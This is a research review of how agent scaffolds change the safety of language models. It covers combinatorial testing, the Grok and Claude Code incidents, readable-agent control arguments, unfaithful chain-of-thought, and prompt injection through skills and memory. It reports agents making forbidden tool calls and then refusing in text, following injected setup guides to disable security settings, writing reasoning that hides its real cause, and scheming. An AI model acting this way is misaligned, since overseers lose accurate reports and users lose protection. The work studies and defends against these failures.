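Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open-weight models on chat and tool versions of 384 harmful requests. For each model, they calculated the percentage of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version.

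| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

The last column shows that a refusal in chat doesn't reliably predict what the model will do with tools. It doesn't show that tools make a model less safe overall, because it leaves out requests that the model answered in chat but handled safely with tools. Command R failed to refuse a third of the requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls on only 11%. The wording of the requests also differed slightly, because the tool versions named specific tools.

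A model's text can even contradict its actions within the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models on requests for protected data, most of them framed adversarially. All six sometimes refused in their final text after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check for authorisation first. A test that checked only the final text would have counted many of these runs as safe.

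Much of the apparent difference between the six models came from how often they used tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time. The benchmark counts most attempts to open sensitive data as violations, so an agent that looked at a record before deciding to refuse would usually fail.

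*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) found that agents that search the web and write reports complied with harmful requests much more often than the same models did alone.

### What might cause the change

The missing answer options are the best-supported cause, because restoring them recovered much of the loss. But they can't explain the results for agents that receive the whole request, and several other causes are plausible.

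Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only how strongly the prompts told the model to check for a problem. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Strong warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by up to 18.7 points. This is good evidence that wording matters, and that prompts meant to improve safety can improve results on one benchmark and worsen them on another.

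System prompts had an even larger effect on tool use. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the prompt included a safety reminder and in 16% when it encouraged tool use. But DeepSeek V3.2 made fewer forbidden calls when encouraged, mostly because it made fewer calls of any kind. Ordinary product instructions may be less harmful than those written for tests. Elstner reports that prompts designed to make agents more goal-directed could produce high rates of scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its user, but that passages from real products' prompts rarely did.

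**Length and extra reasoning.** The extra calls and text that a scaffold usually adds don't seem to be enough on their own to change safety behaviour much. In Gringras's tests, chains with mild instructions used as many calls as chains with strong warnings but changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single call changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points on a set of questions where map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points. In the earlier experiment on agents' memories, extra instructions of equal length also had little effect on harmful compliance.

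**The presence of tools.** Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and is associated with refusal. This signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in all five. But when the researchers restored the signal to its chat level, most models still made most of their unsafe calls. When the change did prevent a call, it was usually by stopping the model from using any tool. The weaker signal can therefore be only part of the explanation.

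A control loop that expects an action at every step may leave a model without an obvious way to refuse. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents never refused harmful tasks in a basic scaffold. Adding a separate safety-reasoning step and an explicit refusal action raised the refusal rate above 90%, and the agents still completed most harmless tasks. The experiment added both at once, so it doesn't show whether the missing refusal action was the main problem.

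A scaffold could also raise harmful compliance by helping a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail. This happened with some of the household agents that learned from memories, but this explanation doesn't fit the chemistry results. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on science questions from 62% to 76% and left its rate of harmful answers to plain requests at 2%. DrugAgent greatly reduced accuracy, yet had the highest rate of harmful answers.

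Nobody has yet identified which part of the science agents makes the attacks succeed more often. Lee and colleagues disabled tools in STELLA and Biomni, and memory in STELLA, and repeated the adaptive attack with two models. The success rate changed by at most 6 points, whereas the complete scaffolds had raised it by 26 to 54. That makes the agents' instructions or control loops more likely causes, but the test didn't remove every tool, because STELLA needed its code interpreter to produce an answer.

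## Why stacked layers are hard to predict

Disabling one part of an agent at a time, as Lee and colleagues did with the science agents, can fail to find a cause if two parts matter only together. Anyone who tests the layers of a scaffold separately and tries to infer how the whole will behave has the same problem. The case against relying on such tests has five premises:

1. A model's output can depend on everything in its context, including text that has nothing to do with the behaviour in question.
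2. Each optional layer doubles the number of possible combinations.
3. The effect of two layers together isn't always the sum of their separate effects.
4. The model's own output partly determines which layers are active during a run.
5. Different people write the layers and change them without telling each other.

If the first four premises are true, testing each layer separately doesn't establish how the whole system behaves. If the fifth is also true, even results from testing the whole system go out of date. All five are true of current agents, but some cause less trouble than you would expect from the argument.

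### Any text can affect any behaviour

On 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

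xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to find out which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread instead of refusing. The harm therefore came from a directive combined with text that strangers had written. xAI's statement does not make clear whether any of the lines would have been harmful alone.

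Other factors may have contributed besides the restored lines. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek adds that Grok's training probably played a role.

Someone who read these lines carefully might well have predicted that Grok would echo hateful posts, so the case is better evidence that a company may not know what text its model is receiving than that the effects of text can't be predicted.

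Most text probably has little effect on most behaviour, contrary to what the first premise might suggest. In McMillan's experiment, for example, padding an instruction file with unrelated material made no detectable difference. But a tester still has to find the exceptions, which can be surprising. In a case described below, limiting the length of a coding agent's messages made its code worse.

### Thirty optional layers

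Suppose a company's agent has 30 optional layers, such as skills and tool sets, and each can be on or off. There are 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) possible combinations, so testing one per second would take 34 years.

Testers can do much better if they assume that each failure depends on at most two layers. They then need to cover the 435 pairs of layers, each in four settings: both on, both off, and either one on without the other. That makes 1,740 settings, and eight configurations are enough to cover them all:

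- In one configuration, every layer is off.
- Each layer is on in exactly four of the other seven configurations, and no two layers are on in the same four.

Seven configurations contain 35 different sets of four, so each of 30 layers can be turned on in its own set. An eighth configuration has every layer off, which covers the case where any two layers are both off. Any two layers are also both on at least once, because two sets of four chosen from seven must overlap. And because their sets differ, each layer is on at least once while the other is off.

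Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the minimum number of tests for k layers as the smallest n for which C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Seven tests can cover only 15 layers, so eight is the minimum for 30. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011) credit the general result to Katona and, independently, to Kleitman and Spencer.

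None of these eight configurations has all 30 layers on. If the company's product runs with all 30 on, the company should test that configuration too. The eight can also miss a failure that occurs only when three particular layers are on together.

### What randomness adds

A single clean run of each configuration proves little, because a model can respond differently each time. If a configuration fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 runs, so a tester needs about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. With one failure in 300 runs, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

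Testing eight configurations to this standard takes 2,400 clean runs. To be 95% confident about all eight together, the tester would need about 505 clean runs of each, or 4,040 in total. Either result applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

The table shows how the work grows if failures can depend on more than two layers. The numbers of configurations for three, four and six layers are upper limits from a standard argument about random choice. If n randomly chosen configurations miss fewer than one setting on average, some set of n configurations must miss none.

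| Layers involved in a failure | Settings to cover | Configurations needed | Runs, at 300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 1,740 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Up to 3 | 32,480 | At most 78 | 23,400 |
| Up to 4 | 438,480 | At most 202 | 60,600 |
| Up to 6 | 38 million | At most 1,109 | 332,700 |
| Any number | – | 1.07 billion | 322 billion |

Careful designs need far fewer configurations than these limits. For 12 layers and failures that depend on three of them, the random argument gives 56 configurations, but Lawrence and colleagues report that 15 are enough. The number of combinations is therefore not an impossible problem by itself, and the number of layers involved in a typical failure matters more.

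### Does the pattern from ordinary software carry over?

Failures in ordinary software usually involve few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compiles counts of how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger known failures. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

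The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", though it adds that no method guarantees finding every defect. Testing pairs of factors isn't always enough, even in ordinary software. For the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise tests found more than 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

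Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software whose variables have a small set of values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Agents meet neither condition. A layer can be on or off, but its author can also word it in countless ways. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, reworded the same scaffold components three times and ranked six configurations under each wording. The rankings correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49. In a preliminary test of order, the best arrangement of two components scored 62% higher than the worst. An agent's behaviour also depends on sequences of events, because each tool result changes the context for the next call.

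Agent failures are also often intermittent, whereas many software faults appear every time their conditions hold. A covering array specifies which configurations to test, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs each one needs.

Researchers have used covering arrays to test neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that this work assumes most failures involve few factors, and has focused on generating varied tests rather than predicting the effects of combinations. Nobody seems to have made a count like NIST's for language-model agents. Until someone does, covering all pairs is a sensible minimum for testing an agent, but there is no good basis for calling it exhaustive.

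### Whether separate effects add up

Liu also tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered HotpotQA questions with each combination. F1 scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten runs, the model's average F1 was 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components.

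The scores were surprisingly close to additive. A formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each component explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 combinations. Adding a term for each pair of components made the formula worse at predicting combinations it hadn't been fitted to. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently.

That conclusion is too strong, because most of the variation comes from a single component. A calculation from Liu's 32 scores shows that the presence or absence of tools explains about 86% of the variation. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about two-fifths of the remainder, and the rest comes from interactions between components or from chance.

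Chance may account for much of the apparent interaction between layers. In Liu's most striking example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection. The second figure relies on a score of 0.254 from one run, and the same configuration averaged 0.170 over ten runs. The ten-run averages still show a smaller reversal, in which structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.018 when added to tools alone and raised it by 0.027 when added to tools and reflection.

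A larger interaction appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With every component except planning, the model solved 42%. Adding planning reduced this to 24%, a drop about three times as large as planning's average effect across all combinations. This comparison also comes from a single run of 100 problems.

Developers often test components by adding or removing one at a time. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that this can mislead, because two components that help only in combination show no benefit when either is added alone. Four components have 16 possible combinations, but testing eight well-chosen ones is enough to separate each component's own effect from the effects of pairs, though not to fully separate the effects of different pairs from each other.

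In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect of combining scaffold components from the effect of each one alone. They recorded agents' actions on a set of tasks, then calculated how likely each configuration of model and scaffold was to take each recorded action. These likelihoods give each configuration a position in a space with many dimensions, and adding a component moves it. To predict the effect of two components together, they added the movements each one caused alone.

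The table compares the predicted and measured movements. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The last column is the size of the prediction error relative to the measured movement, calculated from the cosine assuming both movements have the same length.

| Tasks | Components added | Median cosine | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | 2 | 0.90 | 45% |
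| τ-bench | 3 | 0.82 | 60% |
| SWE-bench | 2 | 0.81 | 62% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2 | 0.63 | 86% |

This is the best evidence against the third premise, because the predictions are clearly better than guesses and can be made without testing the combined scaffold. But the errors are large, and they grew when Fujikawa and colleagues added a third component. The method measures changes in ordinary actions, so a good prediction would not rule out a rare dangerous action.

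Interactions measured on one model may not hold for another. Anand and Chattaraj mapped which pairs of instructions interfere with each other, and their results for different models correlated at only 0.23 to 0.28. The map is useful for choosing which pairs to test first, but it is a poor substitute for testing them on the model in question.

### Layers that switch on during a run

A tester can control which skills an agent has installed, but the agent may not open them, as happened in many SkillsBench runs. The context can therefore contain different instructions in two runs of the same configuration.

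Repeated tests of the whole agent partly solve this problem, because they sample the agent's choices in their natural proportions, but they work poorly for rare combinations. Suppose an agent opens each of two skills in 10% of runs, independently of each other. It then opens both in only 1% of runs. A test of 300 runs would include the combination about three times, with a 5% chance of missing it entirely. An interaction that causes trouble in half of the runs where both skills are opened could easily escape notice. The covering array doesn't help, because it guarantees only that both skills are installed together.

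A tester can easily study the combination by forcing the agent to load both skills, but this doesn't measure how often the agent would load both on its own. That frequency also depends on the tasks. If customers start asking for something new, combinations that were rare during testing may become common.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the product. Anthropic's interface for calling the models directly was unaffected.

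| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug that repeated this every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final responses | 16 April | 20 April | Worse coding, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

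Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

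Anthropic had tested the word limits internally for several weeks and seen no problems. It found the drop in coding quality only when it removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. It says the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't say which ones.

Such a small drop is easy to miss. If an agent normally passes 60% of its tests, it would take about 4,200 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57%. Comparing both versions on the same tasks would reduce this number, but probably not to a few dozen.

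This case also offers some support for testing individual layers, since Anthropic eventually found the fault by removing single lines. But it removed each one from the complete prompt, and testing the word limits in an otherwise empty prompt might not have revealed anything.

Users often can't tell where such a decline comes from. Ben Sghaier (2026) reports in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that developers regularly notice worse results after scaffold updates but blame the model. Comparing system prompts wouldn't always reveal the cause either. *Harness Engineering* found that in eight coding agents, rules about behaviour moved from prompt text into configuration settings over 90 days.

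A company can protect itself by fixing the version of every layer and testing again before it accepts an update. This works for files the company controls, but not for text that arrives during a run, such as the posts that Grok was answering, or for services that a supplier updates remotely. Gringras points out that developers also have no way to mark an instruction as safety-critical so that a scaffold can't override it.

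Most updates may also be harmless, since the 35 releases that Ben Sghaier tested brought no significant change in quality. So an old test result is often still roughly right, but the only way to know is to repeat at least part of the test.

### Do stronger models make the problem disappear?

Stronger models may be less sensitive to unnecessary layers. In Liu's experiments on HotpotQA, the best combination of components beat the full set of five by 32% with Llama-3.1-8B and by 19% with the 70-billion-parameter version. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was less than 1%, and every configuration tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398. These question-answering tasks took at most four steps, so unnecessary layers could still matter more in long agent runs.

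The trend isn't reliable across models. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) tested six models with three scaffolds of increasing strictness. The more verbose scaffolds lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the more capable models, by 29 to 38 percentage points, mostly because the model broke format rules. A model with only two billion parameters succeeded 91.7% of the time with each of the three scaffolds. The experiment had only one model at most levels of capability, so it can't establish a general pattern, but it does show that a capable model can still suffer from this kind of interference. The word limits in Claude Code also affected Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest model.

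A layer can also affect strong and weak models in different ways. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared 176 settings that varied planning, tools and context management. For weaker models, a planning tool kept runs going long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both success and cost. For stronger models, it mainly cut repeated checks after an edit, which saved money but hardly changed accuracy. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the tool's effect on the stronger models. Gringras found that the same map-reduce scaffold made Opus 4.6 worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 better.

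The small average differences that Liu and Han measured between production scaffolds are a better reason for optimism, because they mean a developer can often predict an agent's ordinary pass rate to within a few points. But the pass rate is little help in predicting rare failures. If a new layer raised the rate of destructive actions from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 100, the pass rate would fall by at most about one point. A test of 445 tasks, as large as Liu and Han's, would probably not detect that drop, but a developer who checked the logs for destructive actions would find four or five.

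## Whether scaffolding makes a system easier or harder to control

The scaffold records an agent's plans, notes and tool calls as text, so a developer can search the logs for destructive actions. In 2023, several writers argued that this readable text would make agents built on language models easier to control than other kinds of advanced AI. But outsiders can also influence an agent through text, because its context window holds web pages, emails and downloaded skills alongside its instructions.

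### The case for readable agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) gives the most detailed version of the argument. The paper notes that a language agent keeps its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences. In Smallville, for example, a simulated town of language-model agents, a program recorded what each character observed and had the model write a plan for the next day. If an agent like this planned to gain power over people, an overseer could find the plan in its files. A less capable AI system could even read the files automatically.

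People can also state an agent's goals in words and edit them later. Earlier systems often learned from a numerical reward that failed to capture what their designers wanted. One learned to steer a boat in circles, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. An instruction such as "Try to win the race" makes that mistake much less likely, because a language model has learned from human writing what winning a race involves.

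The last premise is that a scaffold can split work into parts that people or programs can check. Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, proposes that an agent compare each plan with its goals and ask for human inspection if the plan might violate them. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposed building systems from simpler parts that people understand, to keep the whole within roughly human abilities, but gave few technical details. One commentator's *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* suggests a coordinating model that was never trained on code and has to request each software component by writing a specification in plain English.

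Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible benefit with an earlier estimate by Carlsmith, which implies a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. The estimate multiplies four probabilities:

- Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4).
- Some systems then meet situations that lead them to seek power (0.65).
- This permanently disempowers humanity (0.4).
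- The outcome is an existential catastrophe (0.95).

If readable agents cut the first and third probabilities tenfold and halve the second, the total falls to 0.05%. If they instead halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it falls to 1.9%. These results differ almost fortyfold, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either, so the calculation illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

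Their assumption that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent is also out of date. A coding agent in 2026 receives descriptions of its tools and usually a system prompt that explains its role. This weakens their argument that a model that had developed its own goals could hardly steer the agent in secret. Their other argument is stronger. The weights don't change during use, so a long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people can read it. That still helps if someone does read it, but Herd warns that capable agents will produce far more text than people can review, and that training may push models to hide information in it.

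Even if the argument works, it covers only accidents. Yum objected in 2024 that easier-to-align agents are also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim concerned only humans losing control of an AI system. Conjecture likewise says its proposal would not prevent misuse.

### Problems with relying on readable text

A sentence in a goal file affects an agent only through the model and the program that use it. A programmer could write a scaffold that treats every stored task as something to avoid, and its goal file would look normal. That example is contrived, but text can also have effects that nobody intended. In 2023, researchers found "glitch tokens", strings that made some GPT-3 models respond erratically. Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. One user said that he asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes and that it then tried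 to report them to the UK tax authority, which few people reading the goal would have predicted.

Open-source development may favour the wrong scaffolds, because people tend to copy and modify the ones that get results, such as making money. A scaffold that exaggerates its success could spread in the same way. This was speculation in 2023, but Shao and colleagues later found a similar effect in an automated search, where optimising a workflow for coding made it refuse far fewer harmful requests.

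Separating a system into parts can also make it harder to control, because an agent may be able to change a goal in its own files with a single edit. Some agents already rewrite their own instructions and code. A goal file is therefore reliable evidence of what an agent is working towards only if the agent can't write to it, or if something outside the agent records every change.

### Whether written reasoning matches behaviour

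Overseers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often unfaithful. In one kind of test, researchers plant a suggested answer in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

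Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had considered an early result of this kind, and replied that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The results for Claude and DeepSeek weaken the second reply. The first doesn't fit how agents work, since any search result or comment in a file can contain a hint. The problem can also occur without a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites evidence of models contradicting themselves on ordinary questions, for example by answering "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?" It also reports cases, found with its own method, where the written reasoning contained no false explanation but a reader still couldn't have predicted the action from it.

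Tests with planted hints may make reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer. According to the literature review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

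A scaffold can make what a model writes have more effect on what the system does. If one call writes a plan and a fresh call carries it out with no other information, the plan has to affect what happens, because nothing else connects the two calls. The plan may still omit the reason for a step. "Move the backups to the new folder" could be part of a tidy-up or of an attempt to hide them. Reading plans is therefore a good way to catch problems that are visible in the text, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend using written reasoning for monitoring, with further checks before anyone treats it as an explanation. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning relied on it as an explanation in their methods or safety claims.

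### Telling an agent not to delete files, or preventing it

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem with actions, in which AI systems promise to follow a procedure and then don't. An overseer can avoid relying on such promises by restricting what the agent can do. Unlike an instruction, a restriction enforced by code holds whatever the model outputs, as long as it covers the action.

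Suppose two agents tidy a company's shared folder. The first has the instruction "Never delete files" in its system prompt. The second has no such instruction, but the operating system blocks it from deleting anything in the folder.

| Event | Agent with the directive | Agent without permission |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs an ordinary delete command | The file is gone | The operating system refuses |
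| The model outputs a command to replace a file's contents with nothing | The directive might have prevented this, if the model had applied it broadly | The contents are gone, if the agent can still edit files |
| The agent has a password for an online storage service | The directive plausibly covers files there too | The limit doesn't apply there |
| A web page contains an instruction to delete files | The model may follow the page instead | The operating system refuses |
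| The owner asks the agent to remove old drafts | The model may refuse or make an exception | The owner has to do it |

A directive can fail even if the model nearly always follows it. If the model complied 99.9% of the time and had 100 occasions a day to delete something, it would wrongly delete a file about once every ten days. The advantage of a directive is that a model can apply it to cases nobody listed in advance.

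Enforced limits are easy to get wrong. Removing an agent's delete tool doesn't stop it from deleting files if it still has a command line. On Linux and macOS, making a file read-only doesn't normally prevent its deletion, because permission to delete it depends on the settings of its folder. Removing write access to the folder does prevent deletion, but it also stops the agent from creating or renaming files there, and many programs do both whenever they save. It therefore makes sense to use a limit for the worst outcomes, a directive for the cases the limit misses, and backups in case both fail.

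### How each layer lets in outside text

Prompt injection happens when an agent wrongly treats text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. A bare model receives only what its user sends. Adding a browser or an email tool exposes it to text from strangers, and skills or memory create more ways for injected instructions to reach it.

A skill gives an attacker a particularly direct route, because the agent is supposed to follow its instructions. In their review of agent skills, Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign against ClawHub, a public collection of skills for an agent called OpenClaw. Within weeks of its launch, security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills there, 677 of them published by one account. Some of the malicious skills stole passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and 91% included prompt injections. Download counts were a poor guide to safety,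 since the most-downloaded skill had nine vulnerabilities and someone had raised its ranking with 4,000 fake downloads.

Many other skills are insecure because their developers were careless rather than malicious. An audit by the security company Snyk found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of published skills. Snyk also found that 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) exposed passwords or similar credentials. These figures date from early 2026 and describe a new marketplace with little vetting, so they may not apply to other collections or to ClawHub today.

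Jiang and colleagues recommend four levels of trust. At the lowest, the agent receives only a skill's name and description. At the second, it can also read the instructions. At the third, it can act on them if each action is approved or runs in a sandbox. At the highest, it can act without approval. The control loop has to enforce these levels, because a malicious description could contain an instruction to load the skill. If the model can call tools in the same loop, even instructions it was only supposed to read can lead to actions.

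Checking who wrote a skill isn't enough to ensure that it's safe. A good skill for processing invoices can still do damage if an invoice contains a hidden instruction. A skill that was safe when its author tested it can become unsafe when a website it uses changes.

Memory makes an injection last longer. The danger from a malicious instruction on a web page normally ends with the session, but if the agent saves the instruction as a user preference, the scaffold may retrieve it weeks later without any sign that it did not come from the user. Storing the source with each memory would help only if the scaffold also used the source to restrict what the memory can authorise.

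### The same attacks in three scaffolds

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested all these routes with 128 simulated workflows. Each workflow combined a harmless user request with a malicious instruction in the material the agent had to process. The workflows cover six stages: setting up the agent, adding skills, reading outside content, saving memories, taking consequential actions and recovering from an incident. They ran every workflow three times in each of 14 configurations, without giving the agent access to real accounts or networks.

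Attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, depending on the configuration. The table gives the percentages for the four models tested in all three scaffolds.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| Average | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 |

GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. Overall, the model still mattered more than the scaffold. Averaged across scaffolds, the models' attack success rates ranged from 24% to 67%, a spread about twice as wide as that between the scaffolds' averages. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in every scaffold, though only barely in Hermes. Generally capable models were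 not necessarily safe. For example, attacks on GPT-5.5, which was tested only in OpenClaw, succeeded 75.6% of the time.

Completing the user's task was a poor sign of safety, since 59% of runs in OpenClaw completed the task but were also unsafe. Configurations that identified risks more often generally had fewer successful attacks, but an attack could still succeed after the agent had identified a risk. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw explicitly identified a risk in 92.2% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so at least 46.9% of runs included both. An overseer who read only the warnings in the logs of those runs could easily have concluded that the agent had handled the problem.

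Attacks succeeded most often during setup in all three scaffolds. The user had asked the agent to change settings, and the attacker's text led it to change the security-sensitive ones. This is a serious weakness in enforced limits, because code that blocks deletion is useless if the agent can switch it off while following a malicious setup guide.

The experiment doesn't show which features made one scaffold safer than another. Bai and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds differ in how clearly they present the source of a text and what the user has authorised. GPT-5.4's judgements of the runs matched fixed checks of attack success in 89.7% of a sample, so small differences in the table mean little. Every workflow contained an attack, so the rates don't measure how often agents encounter one in ordinary use.

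### Scaffolds built for safety

The easiest way to stop attacks is to block almost everything. On one set of open-ended tasks, a strict defence called CaMeL allowed no successful attacks, but the agents completed none of the users' tasks. A useful comparison of defences therefore has to measure both how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agents complete.

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically searches for a good balance. It defines a safety scaffold as H = (P, C), where P is a set of policies in ordinary language and C is a program that enforces decisions. C can apply a fixed rule or use a separate model to judge whether an action fits the user's request, and it blocks the action if it fails the check. The agent can't ignore the decision, although the judging model can still be wrong.

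The search works in rounds:

1. One model proposes a scaffold, using the results of earlier attempts.
2. A second model, which never receives the test tasks, rejects rules that depend on superficial details such as a particular file name.
3. The system tests the scaffold on harmless tasks and on attacks, and stops early if it is clearly worse than no defence.
4. Another model analyses the failures for the next round.

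Without the second step, the scaffolds scored at least as well on the tasks used in the search, but 19.5 points lower on new tasks.

They ran a separate search for each of five models in file management, finance and telecoms. The table gives average percentages on tasks that weren't used in the search. The harmful request comes from the user in a direct attack and from outside content in an indirect one.

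| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 50.9 | 40.4 |
| CaMeL | 69.7 | 44.3 | 31.1 |
| DRIFT | 77.1 | 49.3 | 35.2 |
| Progent | 56.4 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

Progent was about as safe as EvoSafeHarness, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. The comparison favours EvoSafeHarness because it could adapt to each model and field while the other defences stayed the same. But when a scaffold it had developed on one benchmark was used unchanged on the open-ended tasks where CaMeL had failed, agents completed 75% of them and no attack succeeded.

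A fixed set of rules doesn't suit every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, resisted most attacks without any defence. Adding CaMeL stopped 4 more of 105 indirect attacks, but Sonnet then completed 19 fewer of 90 harmless tasks. Sonnet also rarely followed instructions in outside text to copy a file to a hidden folder as a "backup", so the search gave it only a reminder and two checks by a separate copy of Sonnet. GLM-5 needed stricter protection, so the search added fixed rules that blocked the copy regardless of the model's output.

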